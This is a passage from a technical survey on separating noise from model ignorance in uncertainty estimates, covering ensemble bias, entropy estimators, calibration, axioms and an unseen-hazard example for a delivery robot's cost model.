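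These methods do not give interchangeable numbers. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* found that the overall level of reported uncertainty differed considerably between types of model on the same task, so a threshold tuned for one type should not be used for another. *Position* (2025) argues that methods of this kind are fundamentally incomplete.

### The shortfall of a small ensemble

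Even perfect draws from the posterior give a biased answer if there are few of them. The average prediction $\hat p$ of $M$ models differs by chance from the posterior average $\bar p$. Chance errors in the noise term cancel over many repetitions, because that term is a plain average. The total is different: $h$ is an arch, so errors in $\hat p$ lower $h(\hat p)$ on average. The second-order expansion used earlier gives

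$$\mathbb{E}[h(\hat p)] \approx h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta)}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)} .$$

The second fraction is the approximate mutual information, so the estimate from an ensemble of $M$ models averages about $1-1/M$ of the true ignorance. On average, it is about 20 percent too low with five models and 2 percent too low with fifty.

The rule is derived for small disagreements, but it also works well for the large disagreement at the underpass. If half of the plausible models give 0.02 and half give 0.98, the true mutual information is 0.595 nats. Two randomly drawn models agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.595. The average estimate is therefore half the true value, as the rule predicts. With four models the average is 0.461, a shortfall of 23 percent where the rule predicts 25. Multiplying the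 estimate by $M/(M-1)$ corrects most of the shortfall.

A bias that shrinks every state's score by about the same share hardly affects which state ranks highest, but it does affect thresholds. A limit of 0.2 nats tuned with five models corresponds to about 0.245 with fifty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* found the estimates fairly stable for ensembles of 2 to 50 members. They also changed little when five-member subsets replaced ensembles of ten, for which the rule predicts a drop of only 11 percent.

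A safety engineer should worry more that the ensemble will miss a minority prediction altogether. Suppose nine in ten plausible models give the bridge a violation probability of 0.05 and one in ten gives 0.45. An ensemble of five has a 59 percent chance of containing only models that give 0.05, in which case its estimate of ignorance is zero. A correction factor doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. It takes 29 models to bring the chance of missing the minority below 5 percent.

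Statisticians who design experiments estimate the same quantity, but their estimates are often biased in the opposite direction. They simulate an outcome from one model and then compute its average probability under a fresh set of $M$ models. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) traces the bias to taking the logarithm of a sample average, and *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) shows that it is proportional to $1/M$. With a fresh set, the logarithm of the average probability tends to be too low, so the estimated information gain tends to be too high. An ensemble uses the same models for both steps, so the average always includes the model that generated the outcome, which lowers the estimate.

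Reuse also caps the estimate at $\ln M$. The average probability of any outcome includes $1/M$ of the probability assigned by the model that generated it, so that model's probability is at most $M$ times the average, and the logarithm of the ratio is at most $\ln M$. *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) gives this proof. The cap is harmless for a yes/no cost, because mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2$ anyway, but it can matter for costs in euros. If noise and model means both follow bell curves, the true mutual information exceeds the five-model cap of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats once the means are spread about 4.9 times as widely as the noise. A five-member ensemble therefore cannot properly distinguish a road where the spread is 10 times the noise (2.31 nats) from one where it is 100 times (4.61 nats).

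### Entropy when there is no formula

Step 4 is harder for continuous costs. If each model predicts a bell curve for the damage, the overall prediction is a mixture with density

$$p(y) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m(y) ,$$

and its entropy is the average of $-\ln p(y)$. For a single bell curve, the logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves a squared distance, whose average is just the variance. For a mixture, the logarithm applies to a sum of exponentials and nothing simplifies. As *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (2017) points out, most mixtures have no entropy formula even when each of their components has one.

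The direct remedy is simulation: pick a model at random, draw a cost from it, compute $-\ln p(y)$, and average over many repetitions. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, replace the simulation with

$$-\frac1M\sum_{i}\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_j e^{-D(p_i,p_j)}\Big) ,$$

where $D$ is a distance between two models' predictions. With the KL divergence as $D$ the result is never below the true mutual information of the ensemble, and with another measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, it is never above it. Take two models that predict the same noise but whose means are two standard deviations apart. The formula gives 0.57 nats with the first distance and 0.22 with the second, while the exact value is about 0.34. These bounds are loose, but Berry and Meger needed only a ranking of inputs, and their method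 ran up to 100 times faster than simulation. The number of distances grows with the square of $M$, which is no great burden for the usual five to ten models.

Both approaches require a probability density or a distance from each model. Depeweg and colleagues had only samples from each network, because the random input $z$ passes through the whole network. They therefore estimated entropy from the gaps between samples. Suppose we draw 500 costs, pick one, and find that its 25th-nearest neighbour is €0.10 away. An interval €0.20 wide then holds about 5 percent of the samples, so the density there is about 0.25 per euro, and its negative log is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$. Averaging the negative log density over all the samples estimates the entropy, up to a small correction.

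To get the split, Depeweg and colleagues first apply the estimator to costs sampled with both $W$ and $z$ varying, which gives the total. Then, for each of many draws of $W$, they apply it to costs sampled with only $z$ varying, and the average of these estimates gives the noise. They warn that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. That is a problem for predicting a robot's next state, but much less so for predicting its cost, which is a single number.

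They also checked whether the split depended on how they approximated the posterior. As a reference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method that samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. On two small test problems, they discarded its first 500,000 steps and kept every tenth of the next 200,000. Their own faster method has a setting $\alpha$ that controls which mismatches with the posterior it penalizes. The split resembled the reference with $\alpha = 1$ but not with $\alpha = 0.5$. As $\alpha$ approached zero, where the method becomes the widely used variational Bayes, the ignorance vanished because the fit attributed uncertainty about the weights to $z$, counting it as noise. The data and architecture were the same each time, so interpreting a split requires knowing how the model was fitted.

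### Costs that add up over a trip

A safety limit usually applies to a whole trip, which the car can simulate with its learned model. To separate noise from ignorance, it has to nest the sampling by drawing one model, simulating $N$ trips with that model held fixed, and repeating this for $M$ models. Trips under the same model differ only by chance, so the variance within each group measures noise. The variance between the groups' means measures ignorance.

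Suppose three models simulate four trips each and count the unsafe steps:

| Model | Unsafe steps per trip | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 5, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 6, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 8, 8, 14, 10 | 10 | 8 |

The average variance within a model is 4, which is the noise. The means 3, 5 and 10 have a variance of 13. About $4/4 = 1$ of that comes from sampling, because even identical models would produce somewhat different means from only four trips each. Subtracting it leaves 12 for ignorance, and adding the noise gives a total of 16.

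The simulation must use the same model for the whole trip. Suppose two equally plausible models give an unsafe step a probability of 0.02 and 0.04, and a trip has 100 steps. With the model fixed, the expected numbers of unsafe steps are 2 and 4, and the variance between them is 1. If the simulation picked a model again at every step, it would turn one persistent error into a hundred small independent ones, which would largely cancel and contribute a variance of only 0.01.

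*A Tale of Two Datasets* (2022) describes the excess in the variance of the means for simulated social networks and shows that it shrinks as the number of inner simulations grows. Depeweg and colleagues used 50 models with 25 simulations each, computed the variances separately for every time step, and used the two parts to penalize risky policies. Their formula for the ignorance part does not correct for the excess. If the noise variance is 100 and the true ignorance is 1, the formula gives 5 on average, so a penalty on ignorance would mostly penalize noise.

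Simulation researchers have long studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between models and trips. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) analyses the trade-off and reduces the bias with the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with parts of the sample left out. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, describes an unbiased estimator whose best number of inner simulations (here, trips) stays bounded however large the budget becomes, so most extra computing should go to more models. That advice suits a posterior that is quick to sample, but when each extra model requires training another network, adding models takes far more computing than adding trips.

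### Calibrating the two parts

Training an ensemble does not ensure that its members disagree by the right amount. Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfident classifiers, divides every logit ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a yes/no cost) by a constant $T$, which moves all probabilities towards or away from 0.5. One constant cannot correct a model that overestimates noise on familiar roads and underestimates ignorance on unfamiliar ones.

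Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. If $f_m$ is the logit of model $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average logit, the adjusted logit is

$$f_m' = \frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1} .$$

The constant $c_1$ acts like a temperature on each model, and $c_2$ scales the models' disagreement. The algorithm tries many pairs of values and keeps the one with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out labelled data.

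If two models predict violation probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45, setting $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$ moves the predictions to 0.013 and 0.763. Mutual information triples, from 0.119 to 0.359 nats. The same constants change nothing at the crossing, where all models predict 0.5. The adjustment is less clean than the description suggests, because it also lowers the noise term from 0.443 to 0.309 nats and raises the average violation probability from 0.25 to 0.39. Recalibrating a cost model this way therefore also changes which actions stay within the limit.

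On twelve text-classification datasets, the method lowered the logarithmic loss by up to 15 percent compared with the best existing calibration. On most of them, five calibrated models did better than fifty with only temperature scaling or no calibration. Heiss and colleagues also compared calibrated fifty-member ensembles trained on a tenth of the data with ones trained on all of it. As the definitions require, ignorance fell with more data on all six tasks, while noise showed no consistent trend. However, the logarithmic loss scores only the averaged prediction, so fitting to it does not directly test the split. If the calibration data contain no flooded roads, $c_2$ has to be extrapolated to them.

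### Estimates without an ensemble

For very large networks even five copies may be too many. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, need only one. Their idea is that if tiny changes to the weights would change a prediction a lot, then plausible models probably disagree about it. With $g$ as the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights,

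$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta) \approx g^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\, g \;\propto\; \|g\|^2 .$$

The last step assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and independent of one another. The noise estimate is $p(1-p)$, and computing both numbers takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On language models, this method was 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample several answers.

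On small classification problems, the ignorance estimates had rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.99 with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The correlation was lowest for medium-sized networks, which had about as many parameters as training examples, and rose again for larger ones. The equal-uncertainty assumption did more harm in regression, where the correlation on a curved function was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation.

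Because the constant hidden in the "$\propto$" sign is unknown, we can rank states by ignorance, but we cannot say whether ignorance or noise is larger in a given state, or compare two networks. For a yes/no cost, $g$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so a prediction of 0.01 gets an ignorance score about 640 times lower than a prediction of 0.5 whose logit is equally sensitive to the weights. This is a safety problem, because a network that confidently predicts that a dangerous road is safe will get a low ignorance score for it.

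*Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (An, Hou and Du, 2025) does not use mutual information. It trains a network to score combinations of a state, an action and a candidate next state, with scores near 1 for combinations that resemble the training data and near 0 for those that don't. To make a prediction, the algorithm starts with many scattered candidates, moves them towards higher scores with small random perturbations, and keeps those that score above a threshold. The spread of the remaining candidates is the noise estimate. The ignorance estimate is 1 if no candidates remain. Otherwise, it combines the network's lack of confidence with a separate measure of how few training data lie nearby.

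They tested it on a simulated robot exploring a room with one area of random temperature readings and one closed-off area. The noise estimate identified the random area with an AUROC of 0.89, meaning a point inside it scored higher than a point outside it 89 percent of the time. The ignorance estimate identified the closed-off area with an AUROC of 0.998. A deep ensemble scored 0.50, which is chance, for the random area and 0.62 for the closed-off area. However, the closed-off area contained no data, which is the easiest case for a method that measures distance from the data directly.

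An and colleagues also acknowledge that training is slow in high dimensions and that their network learns whether an outcome occurred but not how often. If one trip in a thousand over the bridge ended in a crash, the crash and the safe crossing could count equally as valid outcomes, which would make the noise estimate far too high.

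## What proofs show the split cannot do

More models and better calibration make the split more accurate, but some of its faults would remain even with an exact posterior and an unlimited ensemble, because they come from how people interpret the two numbers. It isn't safe to read "noise" as a property of the road or "ignorance" as the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove, although the names suggest both.

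### Why a blank model seems to face mostly noise

Suppose the delivery car knows nothing about a new road, so its cost model treats every violation probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The noise term is the average height of the arch:

$$\int_0^1 h(q)\,dq = 2\int_0^1 -q\ln q\,dq = 2\cdot\tfrac14 = 0.5 .$$

That leaves 0.193 nats for ignorance, so 72 percent of the car's uncertainty counts as noise before the car has received any labels. If the car requested labels only where ignorance exceeded half the total uncertainty, it would never request one for this road.

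Wimmer and colleagues use this example in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to prove that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. It peaks at 0.693 nats, when the car gives equal probability to the road being always unsafe and never unsafe. That car has much less left to learn than the blank one, since a single pass would settle which is true. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models, not lack of knowledge.

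The figure of 0.193 nats is still correct as an expected regret. If the roads' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, knowing each one would lower a forecaster's average loss from 0.693 to 0.5 nats. Sale, Wimmer and colleagues defend adding the two parts on these grounds in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They also say it is controversial in statistics and decision theory to require that ignorance peak under a uniform belief.

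A uniform belief can mean two things. If the car's maker has surveyed thousands of roads and found their violation probabilities evenly spread, 0.5 nats is a sound estimate of the noise on the next one. If the car has no information, the noise is known only to lie between 0 and 0.693 nats. The distribution is the same in both cases, so the split is too. Wimmer and colleagues point to richer representations, such as a set of distributions with no weights attached, but they acknowledge that separating the two uncertainties is not necessarily simpler with these.

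Data will eventually correct a bad noise estimate, but slowly. Suppose the new road is always safe, and the car drives it ten times without incident. Starting from the uniform belief, the car's total uncertainty falls to 0.287 nats. The split assigns 0.252 of this to noise and 0.035 to ignorance, even though the true noise is zero.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of ignorance and noise. In their view, total uncertainty and ignorance should both start at their maximum, because the model has not yet learned anything. If the two share a scale, their difference, which is the noise estimate, starts at zero and can only rise towards the true noise as the model learns. Until it gets there, it is a lower bound on the true noise, so total uncertainty is less than ignorance plus the true noise.

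In their experiments, the noise estimates mostly moved the other way. They trained image classifiers on 1 to 100 percent of two datasets, with ensembles of ten and with the Laplace approximation, and in three of the four cases the noise estimate started high and fell as the data grew. The flat noise estimate in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment is therefore not a general rule. Reducing the classifiers' images to 3 by 3 pixels made accuracy fall sharply, but the ignorance estimates mostly stayed very low.

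### Axioms and alternative measures

Wimmer and colleagues proposed six requirements for a good measure. The table shows how the two splits fare on them for a yes/no cost.

| Requirement | Entropy split | Variance split |
|---|---|---|
| No part is negative | met | met |
| Ignorance is zero when the true probability is certain | met | met |
| Ignorance is highest under a uniform belief | not met | not met |
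| Ignorance grows when predictions spread out around the same average | met | met |
| Noise grows when predictions shift towards even odds with the same spread | not always | met |
| Ignorance stays the same when all predictions shift equally | not met | met |

Mutual information satisfies the requirement in the fourth row, although Wimmer and colleagues list that requirement as violated and Grünefeld and colleagues repeat the claim. Spreading the predictions around a fixed average leaves the total unchanged. Because $h$ is concave, it also lowers the average entropy of the single models, so ignorance must grow. For example, moving two models from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and 0.9 raises ignorance from 0.082 to 0.368 nats. The example in Wimmer and colleagues' paper compares two beliefs with different averages, so it does not test this requirement. Sale and colleagues later listed the requirement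 among those that their entropy measures satisfy.

The violation in the last row is real. A belief spread evenly over violation probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 has 0.027 nats of ignorance, and one spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 has 0.047. They differ because entropy gives extra weight to disagreement about rare violations, which is an advantage for some uses.

The variance split removes this effect but not the problem of the blank model. Under a uniform belief, the total variance is 0.250, of which 0.167 is noise and 0.083 is ignorance, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as noise. Grünefeld and colleagues adopted the variance split on the grounds that it avoids the entropy split's violations. But Sale and colleagues' theorem covers the uniform-belief requirement only for the total variance, not for ignorance.

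The main advantage of the label-wise method is that it shows which outcomes the model is ignorant about. Sale and colleagues treat each possible outcome as its own yes/no question, compute the split for each, and add the results if they need a single number. On one scan of a cancer patient, their ensemble's ignorance was almost zero for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more examples of those two diseases alone. If a cost model predicts collisions, kerb strikes and blocked crossings separately, engineers could direct their labelling budget in the same way.

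Graded harm needs another measure, because entropy ignores the order of the outcomes. A model that gives even odds to "no harm" and "scratch" has the same entropy as one that gives even odds to "no harm" and "death". Numbering the grades and taking the variance accounts for the order, but assumes that every step between grades is equally large. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, instead break the scale into yes/no problems that take the order into account. On 23 tabular datasets, their measures detected prediction errors significantly better than the standard and label-wise ones.

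Training a cost model on a loss that penalizes distant errors more can erase its noise estimate before anyone tries to split it, even though such a loss seems natural for harm. If "none", "minor" and "serious" are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected absolute error is complete certainty in "minor", so a model trained to minimize that error would lose its estimate of the noise.

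### Uncertainty that depends on the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, do without axioms. They start from a decision, with a loss $\ell(a,y)$ for taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action:

$$U = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,y)\big] .$$

Entropy and variance are the special cases in which the action is a forecast and the loss is logarithmic or squared. The car, however, must choose between a road and a detour. Suppose the loss is 100 for a violation and 1 for a detour, which gives the limit of 0.01 used earlier to compare two roads. On the road where the models predict 0.6 or 0.9, the car takes the detour either way, so knowing which model is right would not reduce its loss.

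On the road where half the models predict 0.002 and half predict 0.05, the average is 0.026, so the car again takes the detour and loses 1 unit. If the right model were known, the car would lose 0.2 units in one case and 1 in the other, or 0.6 on average. Not knowing the right model therefore adds 0.4 units to the average loss on this road, yet BALD gives the first road a higher score.

Bickford Smith and colleagues then ask how much of the uncertainty more data would remove. The answer depends on the loss, on how the model learns, and on which data it gets:

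$$\text{reducible part} = U_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\big[U_{\text{after unlimited data}}\big] .$$

The expectation is over the data the world will actually produce. The car has no access to that distribution, so it has to use its own model instead. Mutual information makes the same substitution, which is why it is treated as an estimate of the reducible part of the uncertainty rather than its exact value.

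Their propositions all apply one fact: the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average over the posterior. If the model is meant to approximate the source of the data, and if unlimited data would settle its parameters, it follows that

- predictive entropy estimates the loss that the model will actually suffer on new cases;
- the noise term estimates the randomness of those cases, and also the entropy that will remain after unlimited data;
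- mutual information estimates the long-run fall in predictive entropy, and also how much the next label will really teach about the parameters.

These estimates are the best available given the model's own beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, they can be far off.

To measure the errors, Bickford Smith and colleagues used two models simple enough to solve exactly. One predicted tosses of a fair coin, and the other predicted draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, they compared mutual information with the two quantities it estimates, which are how much the model would learn from the next observation and the long-run fall in entropy. Averaged over 50 random datasets, mutual information was closer to the first. Both errors shrank as the number of observations grew.

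Suppose the car starts with a uniform belief about the crossing, where half of all passes are unsafe, and its first recording is labelled unsafe. The average prediction is now 2/3, predictive entropy is 0.637 nats, and mutual information is 0.137 nats, which suggests that enough data will lower the entropy to 0.5. Enough data will instead raise it to 0.693, because the true odds are more even than the car believes. The next label will reduce the car's uncertainty about the crossing by 0.085 nats on average. Mutual information therefore differs from the next label's average effect by about 0.05 nats, and from the long-run change in entropy by 0.19.

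This helps to explain why choosing labels by BALD gave better classifiers in the labelling experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, even though plain predictive entropy better estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. Active learning chooses only the next label or two, so the relevant quantity is how much the model will learn from those labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that this holds everywhere, and they point out that scores aimed at predictions can beat BALD, which is aimed at parameters.

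That does not help a threshold for caution, which is meant to respond to everything the car has yet to learn. After ten safe passes over the road that is always safe, mutual information is 0.035 nats, but further data will eventually remove all 0.287 nats of predictive entropy.

### A hazard that training never visits

More data did lead to the truth in those exactly solvable models, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary data never help. The car's route illustrates it well. Suppose all the training recordings come from the crossing, where violations are coin tosses. The car has never entered the flooded underpass, where whether a pass is a violation depends entirely on a hidden fact $J$, namely whether the road under the water has collapsed. The odds are even. If the road has collapsed, every pass is a violation, and if not,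 none is.

A million recordings of the crossing carry no information about $J$, so the mutual information at the underpass is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats with or without them. The noise there is zero, because anyone who knew $J$ could predict the outcome with certainty. A single test drive through the underpass would remove all the ignorance.

Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would explain away. If that means more data from the same source, the uncertainty at the underpass is not epistemic, so it would have to be noise. But the noise there is zero by the standard measure. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the usual definition and the standard measure, and divides uncertainty into three kinds: noise, ignorance that more data from the same source would remove ("sample-reducible"), and ignorance that only data from another source would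 remove ("mechanism-reducible").

The result also holds when the road's condition does not fully determine whether a violation occurs at the underpass. Suppose the violation probability is 0.9 if the road has collapsed and 0.1 if it has not. Ignorance stays at $\ln 2 - h(0.1) = 0.368$ nats however many recordings the car has of the crossing, while ten test drives reduce it to at most 0.006. The result also extends to hazards that appear rarely in training. If one recording in a million comes from the underpass, Young's bound implies that after 780,000 recordings the expected ignorance is still at least a quarter of its original value. This should worry companies with large fleets more than the pure case, because rare hazards are more common than hazards nobody has ever met.

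Young accepts the objection that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data, not by more of the same, but points out that this makes reducibility depend on how one gathers data, which is what the three-way division expresses. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen already allowed for this by defining uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. Young complains that practice does not allow for it. Engineers respond to high ignorance by collecting more recordings from ordinary driving, and researchers validate a measure by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did. The car's maker can tell from a high score that something is unknown, but not whether to collect more data or different data. Calibration checks on ordinary driving don't help either, since a model that gives the underpass even odds is perfectly calibrated.

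BALD can handle the pure case. If somebody adds a recording of the underpass to the pool of unlabelled examples, BALD gives it the highest possible score. The failure happens earlier, when nobody sends a car to make the recording.

### How much an observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for how much a new observation $z$ reduces ignorance about a future outcome $y_\star$. The information that $z$ and $y_\star$ together carry about $J$ is the same whichever we count first:

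$$I(J;z) + I(J;y_\star\mid z) = I(J;y_\star) + I(J;z\mid y_\star) .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(J;y_\star) - I(J;y_\star\mid z)}_{\text{fall in ignorance}} = \underbrace{I(J;z)}_{\text{what } z \text{ teaches}} - \underbrace{I(J;z\mid y_\star)}_{\text{what } z \text{ would add to } y_\star} ,$$

where every term is also conditional on the data so far. In the version of the underpass with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, one test drive teaches 0.368 nats about the state of the road. Of these, 0.146 are information that the car would gain even if it already knew how the later trip went. They therefore do nothing for the prediction of that trip, and ignorance about it falls by only 0.222 nats. Choosing the observation with the largest difference, as Young recommends, can lead to different labels from BALD, which looks only at the first term.

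When ordinary data can provide no information about $J$, the first term is zero and the difference cannot be positive, so the data never reduce ignorance on average and may increase it. In an extreme case, $J$ and $y_\star$ are independent coin tosses and a sensor reports only whether they match. Knowing $J$ would not help predict $y_\star$ before the report but would determine it afterward, so the report raises ignorance from 0 to 0.693 nats.

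Young observed a milder version in a simulation with two candidate models of a smooth function. The models were identical over the range the data covered, but one allowed larger swings beyond it. As the number of observations inside the range grew from 2 to 32, ignorance about a point just outside rose at every step, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Total uncertainty cannot rise on average when data arrive, so the noise estimate must have fallen by at least as much. If ignorance rises during data collection, the cause could be data from the wrong range rather than a bug.

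The same fact supports a statistical test. If ordinary data cannot distinguish the candidate models, ignorance cannot fall on average, so a clear fall shows that the data are useful. The test gave no false alarms in ten runs on a case where the data were useless, and it detected the benefit in all ten runs on a case where they helped. But it requires an exact list of candidate models, which nobody has for a real road, and a flat curve is inconclusive because ignorance may be falling slowly.

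### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

So far we have assumed an exact posterior. In practice the car uses an ensemble instead, and Young proves two theorems about how far the ensemble's disagreement can be from true ignorance.

The first theorem covers networks that train on a large number of simulated cases. For example, half of the simulated cities might have an underpass where the violation probability is 0.1, and the other half one where it is 0.9. In each city, the network sees recordings of the crossing and has to predict the outcome at the underpass. The recordings don't reveal which kind of city it is, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.5, and every network that trains long enough learns to make it. The networks then stop disagreeing, even though ignorance is still 0.368 nats. Young tested ensembles of eight small networks on such a task, and their estimate of mutual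 information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Good training causes this failure because it turns every member into the average of the plausible models, just as averaging a hundred networks per member does.

The other theorem is about linear models with more weights than training examples, which stand in for large networks trained on one fixed dataset. The data determine only some combinations of the weights, and gradient descent leaves the rest at their random starting values. If $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input $x$ is

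$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P x \rVert^2 ,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ about which the training data say nothing. The correct Bayesian variance has the same form, with the standard deviation $\tau$ of the prior in place of $\alpha$. The ensemble is thus wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and an engineer who doubles the starting weights quadruples the reported ignorance without changing the data. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9 percent.

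In this case the factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks roads correctly by ignorance, and only thresholds are affected. Young also mentions earlier work showing that ensemble members become true samples from the posterior if their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. Ordinary ensembles stop training early and have tuned starting weights, so they fall somewhere between the cases the two theorems cover.

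Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion by interpreting ensembles in frequentist terms, as a measure of how much a fitted model would change if the data were drawn again. They prove that, with enough data, the second-order formula for mutual information still holds if we replace the variance across the posterior with the variance of the fitted prediction across fresh datasets. That variance is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ examples, so doubling the data halves the ignorance. Resampling the training data imitates drawing fresh datasets, so resampling recovers the Bayesian quantity without a prior. In a small logistic regression, the curves from 100 resampled fits looked much like those from 100 draws from the true posterior, and the two estimates of ignorance agreed closely.

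This is consistent with Young's results, because the proof assumes that the data can identify the parameters. At the underpass the data can't, so ignorance doesn't fall. Jain and Bates's argument is therefore reassuring about roads the car drives often, but it doesn't cover hazards the car has never encountered.

Even on familiar roads, the theorem supports only the smaller part of the estimate, the part due to the data. The proof works with a single best-fitting model for each dataset. If training always found that model, the random seed would make no difference, but in the real networks that Jain and Bates tested, seeds accounted for most of the measured disagreement. Support for the larger part, due to seeds, comes from the practical record of ensembles, and Young's formula suggests that the size of this part may depend on a training setting.

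### Why labels cannot reward honest ignorance

A simpler approach would be to train a single network to output a distribution over violation probabilities instead of one probability. The distribution would be narrow where the network's ignorance is low and wide where it is high. The network would train on ordinary labels, like any other classifier. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the usual losses for this purpose reward false certainty.

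A common training loss is the logarithmic loss averaged over the reported distribution. Suppose the car has recorded one safe and one unsafe pass. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is a broad hump around 0.5, and reporting it gives an average loss of 0.833 nats per label. Reporting complete certainty that the probability is 0.5 gives only 0.693. Because the logarithmic loss is convex, spreading the report around its mean always raises the loss. The network therefore learns to report certainty after two passes, just as it would after two thousand.

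Designers usually add a penalty for straying too far from a uniform distribution, so the reported ignorance depends on the weight of that penalty. Bengs and colleagues note that with a suitable penalty on distance from a chosen prior, the exact Bayesian posterior minimizes the loss. But the designer has to supply the prior, because labels are samples of outcomes, not of the violation probability itself. They therefore provide no true value of ignorance to train against.

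A different loss function will not solve this. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, extends the negative result from particular losses to loss functions in general, for continuous costs as well as classes. For example, the car's model puts all its weight on a violation probability of 0.5 at the crossing, but splits it equally between 0.02 and 0.98 at the underpass. The predicted probability that the next label is unsafe is 0.5 in both places, so any given report has the same expected loss in both. If "certainly 0.5" is the best report at the crossing, it is also the best report at the underpass, where it wrongly implies that the violation probability is known.

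Ensembles avoid this problem because each member is trained only to predict outcomes. But by the same argument, no loss on single labels can correct the members' disagreement when it is too small or too large.

The argument depends on scoring each label separately. Under the car's beliefs, two passes through the underpass have a 96 percent chance of ending the same way, compared with 50 percent at the crossing, so a loss on pairs of labels from the same place could reward an honest report. But most training sets have no more than one label for any exact state, so a designer has to form pairs by treating neighbouring states as the same place. This assumes that the danger doesn't change between them.

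## Tests where the true uncertainty is known

Single labels can't be used to train a model to estimate its ignorance accurately, or to check how well it separates ignorance from noise. Averaging the loss over a million passes through a million different states gives only the sum of noise and regret.

Researchers therefore usually judge ignorance estimates indirectly. They check whether the estimates rise on inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection), or whether labelling the inputs that have the highest estimates produces a better model (active learning). Grünefeld and colleagues tested more directly by comparing with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but they measured agreement with a posterior, which is itself an estimate. A proper test needs the true probability for every input. We can get it by collecting many labels for each input, or by generating the data from a known formula,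 as Bickford Smith and colleagues and Young did in their small experiments.

### Many labels for one image

CIFAR-10H, a widely used dataset of this kind, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If 45 people call a photograph a cat and 5 call it a dog, researchers take 0.9 and 0.1 as the true probabilities. The noise is then 0.325 nats. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 has a regret of 0.293 nats, although "cat" is still its most probable label.

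Fifty labels per image are enough to measure regret this way, but five are too few. Suppose people are evenly divided about an image and a model correctly predicts 0.5. Five labels will often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance, so the entropy of the labels averages 0.577 nats instead of the true 0.693. The difference of 0.116 nats is counted as regret, even though the model's prediction is correct. With fifty labels, this false regret averages only 0.010 nats.

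More labels can't fix a mismatch between what people disagree about and what the model should predict. If fifty evaluators watch the same lane change, their labels show how opinions about it vary. That variation is the right reference for a cost model that predicts evaluators' verdicts, but not for one that predicts collisions. If all fifty overlook the same cyclist, as Xing's inattentive evaluators might, the reference is wrong.

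### Fourteen methods ranked by regret

Paplhám and colleagues used repeated labels to check whether the indirect tasks identify the methods that estimate regret best. They tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, on CIFAR-10H and on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with many guesses of each person's age. They also used eight datasets from DCIC, a collection of images with several labels each, covering subjects such as plankton and tree species.

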